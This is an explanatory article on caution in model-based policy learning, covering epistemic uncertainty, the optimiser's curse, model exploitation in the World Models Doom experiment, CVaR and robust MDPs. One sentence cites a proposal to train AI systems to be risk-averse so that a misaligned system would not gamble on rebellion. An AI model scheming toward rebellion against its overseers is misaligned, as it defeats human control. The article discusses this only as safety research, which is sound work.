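# Conservatism and risk aversion in model-based policy learning: avoiding known hazards with an uncertain model

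## How a policy is learned from a model, and where hazards enter

Conservatism and risk aversion make a machine act more cautiously than it would if it trusted its best guess about the world. They are needed most in model-based policy learning, in which a machine first learns to predict the results of its actions and then uses those predictions to decide how to behave. A robot, for example, tests its plans in a simulation that it has learned from data. If the simulation is wrong about where a staircase begins, the plan is wrong too, and a search for the highest-scoring plan tends to pick one that the simulation scores too highly. Engineers have developed several kinds of caution in response, some to guard against bad luck (risk aversion) and others to guard against a bad model (pessimism). Papers often call all of them "conservative".

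### States, actions, rewards and policies

The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford textbook, defines it with five parts. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, fully enough that knowing the earlier history would not improve a forecast. An *action* is something the robot can do next. The *transition probabilities*, p(x′ | x, u), give the chance of arriving in state x′ after taking action u in state x. The *reward* is a number attached to each state and action, and it defines the goal. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

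For example, a wheeled robot might have to cross a yard with a pit in it. Its state might be its position and speed, its actions might be motor commands, and its reward might be some points for arriving and a penalty for falling in.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the discounted sum of rewards averaged over all possible outcomes. Gammelli and colleagues call this kind of objective risk-neutral. Under it, a policy that always earns 7 ties with one that earns 10 nine times in ten and loses 20 the tenth time, because both average 7.

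If the robot had the transition probabilities, it could in principle compute the best policy by working backwards from the last step. It rarely has them, because friction and contact are hard to capture in equations. It could learn by trial and error without a model, but that takes many trials, and in a yard with a pit the robot would fall in during some of them. Model-based methods instead fit a *learned model*, which predicts what follows from each action, and do much of the trial and error using its predictions. A learned model that works from images or other rich input is often called a *world model*. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also counts methods that start from a known model, but the trouble with hazards comes mostly from learned models.

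### The loop

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Run some starting policy, even a random one, and record each transition: state, action, reward, next state.
2. Fit the model, for example by adjusting its parameters to make the squared gap between predicted and recorded next states as small as possible.
3. Search for a policy inside the model.
4. Act on the result in the real world.
5. Add the new records to the data and go back to step 2.

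Step 3 comes in two main forms. In the first, a planner simulates many candidate sequences of actions, executes the first action of the best one, and then plans again from wherever the robot ends up. In the second, the model generates synthetic experience, and an ordinary trial-and-error learner trains on it alongside the real records. The second form goes back to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1991.

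*Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) describes a fairly early version of the loop with neural networks. Its algorithm trains a network on random trajectories, collects new data by letting a planner choose the actions, and retrains on the old and new data together, repeating the last two steps. The repetition matters because the planner reaches different states from a random policy, and a model trained only on random trajectories is least reliable in those states.

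Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same cycle with a limit on harm added to the search. They point out that in any given round, a policy that respects the limit inside the model may break it in the real environment, because the model is still wrong somewhere. The cycle corrects the model's errors after the policy has acted on them, which is fine for a slightly wrong estimate of tyre grip on an open road but can destroy the robot at the edge of a pit.

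In *offline* reinforcement learning, the learner trains on a fixed dataset, with no further contact with the world. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, describe it as the practical choice where gathering data is expensive or risky. Any error about a hazard that remains after the model is fitted therefore persists until someone deploys the policy.

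### Chance and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is a matter of chance (*aleatoric* uncertainty) or because the predictor lacks knowledge (*epistemic* uncertainty). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare predicting a coin toss with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds on both, but a dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, while nothing can settle the toss in advance. At the pit, uncertainty about whether a wheel will slip on a particular pass is aleatoric, and uncertainty about how slippery the edge is in general is epistemic.

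The source of an agent's uncertainty doesn't always matter to its decision. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a standard Bayesian argument that an agent forced to choose right now can ignore the source and use the overall probability. They reply that agents can often refuse, wait, or gather more information, and then it matters a lot whether there is anything more to learn.

Textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data would reduce, which leaves open what data is needed. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty often depends on the choice of model, since a richer model can resolve what a simpler one treats as noise. For example, slipping looks random to a robot without a moisture sensor, but a robot with one can detect the wet patches that cause it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024)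 goes further and argues that the two-way division is too coarse and has caused confusion. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) makes the milder proposal of keeping both terms but always stating which resource would reduce the uncertainty.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives the example in this dispute that is most useful for understanding hazards. All the training data come from one place, where outcomes are coin flips unrelated to some hidden fact. The learner must predict the outcome at a second place, where the hidden fact decides it. Young proves that no amount of data from the first place reduces the learner's uncertainty about this outcome, while a single observation at the second place removes it. If instead one data point in 10,000 comes from the second place, the learner needs on the order of 10,000 points before its uncertainty falls much.

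Driving data will often contain few encounters with hazards such as pits, because the people who collect it steer around them. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore better understood as the part of a model's uncertainty that more data *of the right kind* would reduce.

### Posteriors and ensembles

To plan with epistemic uncertainty, a system has to represent it, and the principled way is to keep several rival models instead of one. Bayes' rule assigns each model θ a weight after seeing the data D:

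p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) · p(θ) / p(D)

Here p(θ) is the model's weight before the data were seen, p(D | θ) is the probability of the data under that model, and p(D) rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The resulting weights are the *posterior*. Gammelli and colleagues give a planning scheme that draws a handful of models from the posterior, simulates each candidate plan in all of them, and picks the plan with the best average return. Ni and colleagues also describe a cruder object, the set of all models that agree with the data wherever there are data, called the *plausible set* here. Models in this set can differ by any amount where there are no data.

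Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large neural network, so practitioners approximate it with an *ensemble* of several networks, trained separately on the same data and given equal weight. Where the networks disagree, the system treats the model as uncertain. Ni and colleagues measure this disagreement as the standard deviation of the networks' average predictions and illustrate it with a toy problem that has two levers. Their dataset contains only pulls of the first lever, which pays out half the time. The networks' predictions agreed closely for that lever but varied widely for the other, where the measured uncertainty was about ten times as large.

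This behaviour is desirable but not guaranteed. Young shows that disagreement can reflect how the networks were trained more than what they have yet to learn. In Young's analysis of an ordinary ensemble that fits its dataset exactly, disagreement is noise left over from the random starting weights, and a training setting fixes its size. When networks are instead trained across many tasks to output the right probabilities directly, disagreement shrinks to zero while the true uncertainty stays the same. In Young's experiments, it fell by three orders of magnitude. Wide disagreement about an untried lever is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but close agreement is much weaker evidence that the lever is safe.

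### What a hazard is, and what can be uncertain about it

The *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a widely used method of hazard analysis in safety engineering, distinguishes hazards from losses. A loss is harm to something people care about, such as an injury. A hazard is a condition of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. The distinction is useful because designers can control the system but not its surroundings. For example, the designers of a chemical plant can prevent a toxic release, which is the hazard, but they can't control which way the wind blows.

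*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares two further definitions of hazard that car makers use. ISO 26262 ties hazards to malfunctions. ISO 21448 also covers dangerous behaviour caused by incomplete requirements or technical limits, even when nothing is broken. Learned policies need the broader definition, because a robot that drives into a pit because its model is wrong may be working as designed.

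In policy learning, a *hazard* is simply a set of states or events that the policy must avoid, and a *known hazard* is one that the designer has named or that is labelled in the training data. ISO 21448 applies "known" to scenarios, which it sorts into four classes by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous (*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, 2023). A hazard can be known even when many of the scenarios that lead to it are not. For example, every robotaxi company knows that its cars could hit pedestrians, but not every scenario in which this could happen. At least three things about a known hazard can still be uncertain.

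Koopman and Widen recount a case in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. Then it lost track of the person and pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath. At that moment it needed the pedestrian's location, not a new concept of danger.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where the designer specifies the failure states exactly and the robot must learn the physics. Knowing the failure states is not enough to avoid them, because some other states lead to failure whatever the robot does next. For example, whether a robot rolling towards a pit can still stop in time depends on its brakes and the ground, which the model has to represent accurately.

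Even a perfect model of the physics would not determine what counts as a hazard, so someone has to decide or supply labels. In one case from Koopman and Widen's collection, a robotaxi was following a long articulated bus. Its sensors detected both halves, but its tracking software kept only the front half, and the car drove into the back half. Safety standards also differ on what counts. ISO 26262 counts only harm to people, while the later UL 4600 includes damage to property and the environment. Neither settles how to classify a robotaxi that freezes in the street to avoid a crash and blocks a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. The *STPA Handbook* warns analysts against using the word "unsafe" to describe a hazard because it leaves the actual condition unstated.

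### The pit, with numbers

The robot in the yard has two routes. The short one runs past the pit and gives a reward of 10 if the robot arrives, or −20 if it falls in. The long one stays well clear of the pit and always gives 7. The pit is on the map and everyone agrees that falling into it counts as a hazard, so only the second kind of uncertainty remains, which is how likely a robot on the short route is to fall. Two models are still plausible given the data. Model A, with weight 0.8, predicts a 1% chance of falling, and Model B, with weight 0.2, predicts a 30% chance.

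| | Weight | Chance of falling | Expected payoff, short route | Payoff, long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 1% | 9.7 | 7 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 30% | 1 | 7 |
| Weighted average | | 6.8% | 7.96 | 7 |

Under model A the short route is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. Under model B it is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. The weighted average is 0.8 × 9.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.96, more than the other route's 7, so an agent that only maximises expected payoff takes the short route, with roughly a 1 in 15 chance of falling into the pit. The routes would tie if the chance of falling were 10%, which would require a weight of about 0.31 on model B.

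The 6.8% chance of a fall is a weighted average of the two models' predictions, and neither model predicts that figure. The plain maximiser would make the same choice for the same reason if engineers had measured this pit thoroughly and found that robots fall in 6.8% of the time, but then there would be nothing left to learn. Here, trips along the short route give evidence about which model is right. By Bayes' rule, one safe trip lowers the weight on model B from 0.2 to about 0.15, and one fall raises it to about 0.88. A thousand trips along the long route would leave the weight at 0.2, because the two models make the same predictions there.

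## Why searching for the best policy makes model errors dangerous

The robot in the yard compared two routes. A real planner may compare thousands of candidate plans and keep the one that scores best in its model, and the search itself can turn an ordinary modelling error into a fall. The case for caution rests on four premises:

1. A learned model errs most where it has little data.
2. Data about hazards are scarce, because people and safe policies avoid hazards.
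3. A search for the best policy favours policies whose danger the model underrates.
4. Some hazards cannot be undone, so a robot cannot learn about them by trial and error.

None of these holds everywhere, and the one about search does most of the work.

### Thin data around hazards

A learned model has to extrapolate wherever it lacks data. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses "knowledge boundary" to mean the edge of the region where a world model's predictions are reliable. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) trained ensembles to predict moves in simulated mazes, using 500 recorded moves for each network. The ensembles predicted 84 to 88% of moves correctly, and a cell-by-cell map of one maze showed that the mistakes occurred where the networks disagreed most.

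Such gaps do little harm to a robot that stays out of them. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) derived a limit on how badly a model can misjudge the extra harm from switching to a new policy. Every term in that limit contains the difference between the old policy and the new one, so a robot that keeps its old policy gets the same results as before, however bad its model is. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that the further a policy departs from the one that collected the data, the less familiar the states it reaches, and errors are more likely in those states.

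Hazard data is scarce partly because it takes many trips to measure a small chance of failure. Suppose careful operators have driven the robot past the pit 100 times without a fall. If the true chance of falling were 3%, 100 safe trips in a row would still happen about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so the record can't rule out 3% with much confidence. Ruling out 0.1% to the same standard would take about 3,000 safe trips, all of them similar to the trips the new policy will make. Bhamidipaty and colleagues list near-failure driving data among the kinds that are expensive, dangerous or impossible to get. Hazard data is easier to get in a game or a hand-built simulator, where the agent can fail as often as needed without harm.

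### The optimiser's curse

Searching for the best policy tends to select one whose value the model overestimates, even when the model is as likely to overrate a danger as to underrate it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that was too high.

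Suppose the robot can choose from 100 short routes past the pit, each with a true 5% chance of a fall, and the model's estimates of that chance have independent errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The estimates average about 5%, but the lowest is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below that, or 2.5%. If the robot takes the route with the lowest estimate, its chance of falling is still 5%. Searching more routes widens this gap between estimated and true risk. The lowest estimate is typically about 3.5% among 10 routes and 1.8% among 1,000.

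In this example, the curse makes the forecast too optimistic but doesn't affect the decision, since all the routes are equally dangerous. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses that the optimiser may be choosing perfectly well and merely expecting too much. The decision suffers when the robot must also compare the short routes with the long one. The long route has a payoff of 7, and a short route is better if its chance of a fall is below 10%. If all 100 short routes really carry a 12% chance, the safest-looking one has an estimated chance of about 9.5%. The robot therefore takes it, for a true expected payoff of 6.4 instead of 7.

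The problem is worse when the model's estimates are more accurate for some routes than others, because the search then favours the options with the noisiest estimates, as Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains. Suppose 50 well-surveyed routes each carry a 5% chance of a fall, with typical errors of 0.2 points in the estimates, and 50 barely surveyed routes each carry a 10% chance, with typical errors of 3 points. The lowest estimate will be about 4.6% in the well-surveyed group and about 3.3% in the other, so the robot will usually pick a route with twice the risk. In a simulation with similarly uneven noise, *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* found that a more powerful search led to lower true value and eventually did worse than picking at random.

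Two conditions weaken the effect. One is shared error. The independent errors in the example are generous to the argument, because a planner scores all its routes in the same model, and if that model overrates tyre grip it flatters every route at once. If half the variance of the errors is common to all routes, the best-looking of the 100 shows about 3.2% instead of 2.5%. The other is a clear winner. Smith and Winkler's correction of 2007 gives figures for three options whose true values lie some distance apart:

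| Gap between true values, in standard deviations of the error | Expected disappointment, in the same units | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper reported a disappointment of 0.22 at a gap of 1. That figure was too low because of a mistake in the simulation, so the curse fades more slowly than the paper first reported.

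### Model exploitation

In reinforcement learning, the same problem is called *model exploitation*, where a policy does well in the learned model by using the model's mistakes. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) describe the best-known case in *World Models*. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a scenario from the video game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs and the player has to dodge. They fitted a world model that predicts the next frame and whether the player dies, then trained a small policy entirely inside it. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game. A "temperature" setting controls how random the model's predictions are.

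| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy survived nearly the whole episode in the model and did slightly worse than random play in the game.

These figures mix two faults, though people often cite them as evidence of exploitation alone. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the policy did, so the policy had no chance to learn to dodge. That failure doesn't depend on the search exploiting the model. Ha and Schmidhuber's early runs, in which the model did produce fireballs, are better evidence for the premise. There, the policy found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed, which is impossible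 in the real game.

The case also shows that the search can exploit model errors even when hazard data is plentiful. The training records contained many deaths, because a random player lasts 210 steps on average.

There is less evidence from deployed systems. Bhamidipaty and colleagues count the robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian as a case of exploitation. The car's model was certainly wrong, but a car can act on a wrong model even when no search has picked out the error, and the published account contains no evidence that one did here.

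A theoretical paper, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), asks whether exploitation can be avoided at all. It calls a model exploitable if the model and the real world rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

Here J is the expected return. If the policies can vary continuously, for instance by changing the probability of each action a little, the paper proves that such a reversal exists for every model that does not reproduce the real ranking exactly, apart from trivial cases in which all policies score the same. The result also holds among policies that are close to the best, so discarding the bad ones doesn't help. However, the theorem covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, and it shows only that a reversal exists. The reversal may be tiny, and a search may never find it.

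### Errors over a long plan

Reversals can be larger when the robot plans further ahead. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets every step of a 10-step plan right 90% of the time and every step of a 100-step plan right 37% of the time. Real models can do worse because the first mistake may put the simulated robot in a state unlike anything in the data, and the model has to predict the next step from there. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the predicted and recorded rewards differed by 0.12 in the first simulated frame and by 1.30 in the seventh.

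*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a limit on how badly a model can reverse the ranking of two policies. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities for any state and action. Suppose one policy has the higher return in the model and the other has the higher return in the real world. For a discount factor of γ, the two margins cannot both exceed δ/(1 − γ)². With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, or looking about 10 steps ahead, the limit is 0.1 on a return that can reach 10. At γ = 0.99, or about 100 steps, it is 10 on a return that can reach 100. Looking ten times further ahead therefore raises the limit from 1% of the maximum return to 10%, though actual reversals may be much smaller.

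Planning only a short way ahead is therefore a partial defence. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested a planner that looks a few steps ahead and replans after every step, on a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the model's predicted returns stayed close to the real ones, and the paper concludes that the policy may not be exploiting the model. This is decent evidence that exploitation isn't inevitable in practice. But replanning has a chance to repair errors on this task because a pendulum that swings the wrong way can swing back, whereas it can't help a robot that has already rolled over the edge of a pit. A short horizon also adds a danger, because a planner that looks three steps ahead won't account for a pit five steps away, even if the robot is already too close to brake in time.

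### Hazards that allow no second try

*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes the usual remedy for a policy exploiting model errors, which is to collect more real data and retrain. This corrects an error only after the policy has acted on it, which is too late if the action led into a pit. Theorists have proved similar impossibility results for learners that get no outside help.

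Whether a hazard allows a second try depends partly on who is learning. A company with a thousand warehouse robots can lose one and retrain the rest, but it can't treat harm to a pedestrian the same way. Some hazards also give warnings, such as a wheel slipping a metre from the edge, and a robot can learn from those with little harm. The premise that there is no second try applies in full only when the first clear evidence of a hazard is the disaster.

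Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose a way to correct the model without visiting the hazard. A person sees two imagined trajectories and picks the more physically plausible one, and the model learns from the choice. In the maze experiments, 1,600 comparisons raised accuracy from 84–88% to 94–97%, although the answers came from a program that knew the true physics rather than from people. The method targets gross errors, such as a robot passing through a wall, but hardly anyone could watch an imagined trip past the pit and tell whether the chance of a fall is 1% or 30%.

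### The objection from expected payoff

Extra caution can be a mistake even when all four premises are true. Suppose an agent starts from a correct prior, updates it by Bayes' rule, and has payoffs that reflect the true value of every outcome. Its expected payoff of 7.96 for the short route already accounts for the chance that model B is right and the −20 for a fall. Forcing this agent onto the long route lowers its average payoff by 0.96 per trip, with no compensating benefit. If avoiding the pit seems worth that loss, then −20 was the wrong number for a fall and should be corrected.

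The optimiser's curse doesn't affect such an agent either. Smith and Winkler's remedy, which the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. If the true chances of a fall vary around 5% by as much as the estimates err, the agent moves every estimate halfway towards 5%, so 2.5% becomes 3.75%. If all the estimates are equally noisy, their order stays the same, but the best of them may compare differently with the long route. If some are noisier than others, the order can change too. An agent that knew the short routes all carry a risk of about 12% would attribute the 9.5% estimate to luck and take the long route, without any added caution.

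*AISC team report* (2023), which covers methods that search less hard for the best policy, correctly accepts that maximising expected utility is always optimal for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs. It adds that the results can be very sensitive to the prior and that the exact calculation may require too much computation. Defenders of caution therefore have to argue that real systems fall short of this ideal in a way that caution improves.

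Real systems only approximate the posterior. An ensemble of five networks, one of which behaves like model B, gives that model a weight of 0.2. If the exact weight were 0.35, the chance of a fall would be about 11%, the short route would be worth about 6.7, and the long route would be the right choice. Ni and colleagues, who train an agent to maximise expected return over an ensemble, found that overestimated values and compounding errors become central problems once explicit caution is removed. Still, an approximation could just as well give model B too much weight, making the robot too timid. An approximate posterior therefore justifies added caution only when combined with the premises about search and thin data. The first explains why the errors that reach the final choice lean towards optimism, and the second explains why the approximation is bad near hazards in particular. Caution built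 on the same approximation has a similar weakness. If the system penalises plans on which its networks disagree, the search will favour plans on which they agree and are wrong.

A deeper problem is that the true model may not be among the candidates. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Abram Demski, 2019) makes this argument about uncertainty over goals, and it also applies to uncertainty about the world. Bayes' rule only shifts weight among the models on the list, so if the edge of the pit crumbles under a heavy robot and neither model A nor model B allows for that, the posterior can't represent the danger. Demski suggests that a learner could correct estimates that have repeatedly proved too high, whatever its list of models, but that this gives little protection against extreme cases it has rarely met. This reply therefore depends on hazard data being scarce and falls being irreversible. If many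 recoverable falls were on record, the robot's designers would see that the forecasts were wrong and extend the list.

The payoffs may also be wrong, and the reply then depends only on the premise about search. If the designers score a fall as 0 instead of −20, the robot prefers the short route whenever the chance of falling is below 30%, even with a perfect model of the pit. Designers do sometimes omit a hazard entirely, as in the Lavaland experiments, where the reward did not include lava. This is less likely for a hazard that someone has already named, but the penalty for a named hazard can still be too small. Pessimism about the physics won't reliably correct that penalty, because the model of the physics may be exactly right. The designers need either caution about the payoffs or a separate limit on the chance of a fall.

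## Risk aversion, pessimism and conservatism told apart

Conservatism in the narrow sense is a third kind of caution, alongside risk aversion and pessimism, and it means avoiding unfamiliar behavior. All three can lead the robot to take the long route, but for different reasons, and they lead to different choices once the example changes slightly.

### Risk aversion

Let Z be the return of a policy, which varies with luck. The simplest risk-averse score subtracts a multiple of the spread, here the standard deviation (SD):

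score = E[Z] − λ · SD[Z]

The short route has a mean of 7.96 and a standard deviation of 7.55, while the long route always yields 7. The robot therefore switches to the long route once λ exceeds about 0.13.

Some methods subtract the variance instead. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) point out that variance does not scale in proportion to the units. If the designers scored the yard in hundredths of a point, the mean would grow 100-fold and the variance 10,000-fold, so the same λ would make the robot far more cautious.

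A worse flaw is that a penalty on spread lowers an option's score even when the spread comes from unusually good outcomes. Suppose a third route pays 7 with probability 0.9 and 27 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 9 and its standard deviation is 6, so with λ = 0.5 it scores 6, and the robot prefers the route that always pays 7, even though the third route never pays less. A penalty on spread therefore violates the requirement in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) that any risk measure be *monotone*, meaning that an option at least as good in every outcome must not get a worse score.

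*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) passes it. It is the average of the worst share α of outcomes, and Gagne and Dayan give a formula that also works when there are only a few possible outcomes:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over ν of { ν − (1/α) · E[max(ν − Z, 0)] }

For the short route with α = 0.1, the maximum is at ν = 10, which gives 10 − 10 × 0.068 × 30 = −10.4. Averaging the worst tenth of outcomes directly gives the same answer, since that tenth consists of the 6.8% of trips that end in a fall and another 3.2% that end safely. With α = 1 the measure is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the single worst outcome, −20. With α = 0.1, the robot in the yard takes the short route only if the chance of a fall is below 1%, whereas a plain maximiser takes it if the chance is below 10%. The third route scores 7, so its occasional bonus doesn't count against it.

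An older measure, value at risk, is only the cutoff for the worst share of outcomes. Falls into the pit make up less than a tenth of outcomes on the short route, so the cutoff for the worst tenth is 10, which does not reflect the pit at all.

Shapiro and Li prove that, because CVaR averages the tail, an arbitrarily small probability of a sufficiently bad outcome can move it by any amount, while value at risk barely changes. If one trip in a thousand ended in a disaster worth −10,000, the mean would drop by about 10 and the average of the worst tenth by about 100. They treat this sensitivity as a weakness but mention that other authors see it as a merit, since large losses ought to count. It is a merit for avoiding hazards, but it also makes the score depend most heavily on the rare outcomes about which the robot has the least data.

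Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) also uses the term. It proposes training AI systems to prefer, for example, a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, so that a misaligned system would rather accept modest payments than gamble on a rebellion. That proposal concerns gambles over money and other resources, not avoiding a hazard with an uncertain model.

### Pessimism

A pessimistic agent judges each policy by the worst model in the plausible set M and picks the policy that does best on that test:

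max over π of min over m in M of J(π, m)

J(π, m) is still an expected return, so the pessimistic agent averages over chance outcomes within each model and assumes the worst only about which model is right. The short route has an expected return of 9.7 under model A and 1 under model B, so the agent values it at 1 and takes the long route.

The weights on the models don't enter the calculation. If the weight on model B fell from 0.2 to 0.02 and the model stayed in the set, the score would still be 1, so the choice of which models to keep matters a lot. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses recorded experience to construct a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. For example, the earlier record of 100 safe trips would give a 95% region from 0 to about 3%. A pessimist using that region would score the short route at 9.1 and take it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in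 *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, instead keep the most probable models until they cover a chosen share of the posterior.

The standard framework for planning this way is the *robust Markov decision process*. In place of one set of transition probabilities for each state and action, the planner has a set P(x, u) of possible ones, and it works backwards from the last step using the worst of them:

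V(x) = max over u of { r(x, u) + γ · min over p in P(x, u) of Σ p(x′) V(x′) }

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the main results of ordinary dynamic programming still hold if the set of possible transition probabilities is *rectangular*, meaning that the worst probabilities in one state can be combined freely with the worst in any other. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, found a way to describe the sets that adds almost no computation.

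Rectangularity makes planning easy but can make the agent too cautious. Suppose the short route has two bends, and the robot's data show that exactly one is slippery but not which. The robot has an 8% chance of falling at the slippery bend and no chance of falling at the other. Whichever bend is slippery, the short route is worth 7.6, more than the long route's 7. But a rectangular set must also include the case where both bends are slippery, even though the data rule it out. In that case the chance of a fall is about 15% and the short route is worth about 5.4, so the robot takes the long route. Without rectangularity, however, the general problem is NP-hard, as Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) note in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, so large cases can take too long to solve.

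Cohen and Hutter object that this line of work assumes approximate knowledge of the transition probabilities everywhere. To get that knowledge, an agent would need to explore, and it would have to observe the failures it is supposed to avoid. This is a good objection to uncertainty sets that are narrow everywhere. Designers can make the set wide where data are missing, but the worst model in the set may then predict disaster for almost any untried action.

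### When the chance of a fall is known exactly

Now suppose that engineers have tested the pit thoroughly and only one plausible model remains, with a chance of a fall of exactly 6.8%.

| Criterion | Short route, two models | Choice | Short route, 6.8% known | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 7.96 | Short | 7.96 | Short |
| Mean minus half the spread of outcomes | 4.18 | Long | 4.18 | Long |
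| Average of the worst tenth | −10.4 | Long | −10.4 | Long |
| Worst plausible model | 1 | Long | 7.96 | Short |

The pessimistic agent now takes the short route, because it had avoided it only in case model B was right. The risk-averse agent still avoids it, because the chance of a fall hasn't changed. Engineers therefore can't rely on pessimism to keep a robot away from a well-understood hazard.

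A theorem by Chow and colleagues seems to blur this distinction. They prove that CVaR equals the expected result when an imaginary opponent changes the model's probabilities to do the most harm within a set limit. At level α, the opponent may multiply the probability of any course of events by up to 1/α. With α = 0.1, it can raise the chance of a fall from 6.8% to 68%. The short route's expected result is then 10 − 30 × 0.68 = −10.4, which equals the CVaR found above. Chow and colleagues conclude that CVaR gives a single way to plan for both bad luck and model error.

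The theorem is correct, but the opponent's budget depends on the designer's choice of α, not on what the robot has learned. Further tests shrink a pessimist's plausible set but don't change the tenfold budget. Multiplying a probability of zero also leaves it at zero, so if the model gives a fall no chance, the average of the worst tenth is 10, however little data the model is based on. A pessimist would still be protected if its plausible set contained a model in which the robot can fall.

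### Uncertainty penalties as soft pessimism

Many practical systems never search for the worst model. They subtract a penalty for disagreement within an ensemble:

score = average of J(π, m) over the models − λ · SD of J(π, m) across the models

The models' values for the short route, 9.7 and 1, have a weighted standard deviation of 3.48, so the route's score falls below 7 once λ exceeds about 0.28. The models agree about the long route, so its score is not reduced. If the chance of a fall is known to be 6.8%, the disagreement is zero and the robot takes the short route at any λ, as the pessimist does.

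Ni and colleagues show why the two behave alike. Strict pessimism admits some models and excludes the rest. A softer version admits every model but adds a charge for its distance from the best estimate m̂, so that far-fetched models count for less:

max over π of min over m of { J(π, m) + κ · D(m, m̂) }

The number κ sets the price of distance. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, the inner minimum has an exact solution. For a single step, where V is the value of the next state, it is

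−κ · log E[exp(−V/κ)] ≈ E[V] − Var[V] / (2κ)

The right-hand side is an average minus a penalty on variance. The same formula applies to the robot's weights on models A and B, where V is the short route's value under each model. When κ is very large, the imaginary opponent leaves the weights alone and the route scores 7.96. At κ = 20, the exact score is 7.63, close to the approximation's 7.66. At about κ = 7.7, the opponent raises the weight on model B from 0.2 to about 0.44, and the two routes tie. As κ approaches zero, the score falls to 1, which is the strict pessimist's score.

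The argument applies less cleanly to real systems. In the derivation by Ni and colleagues, the variance is that of the next state's value under the true dynamics, so it measures chance rather than ignorance. Practitioners replace it with disagreement across an ensemble, which Ni and colleagues call a practical surrogate. They report that earlier papers interpret the penalty as covering chance, ignorance or both.

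The interpretation affects what a robot does. Ni and colleagues describe two early offline methods from 2020. If MOReL's ensemble disagrees about an action beyond a threshold, MOReL treats that action as leading to a permanent state with a large penalty. MOPO subtracts a milder penalty based on aleatoric uncertainty. At the thoroughly tested pit, MOReL's rule would not apply a penalty, but a penalty like MOPO's would remain because the outcome of each trip still depends on chance.

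### Single actions and whole policies

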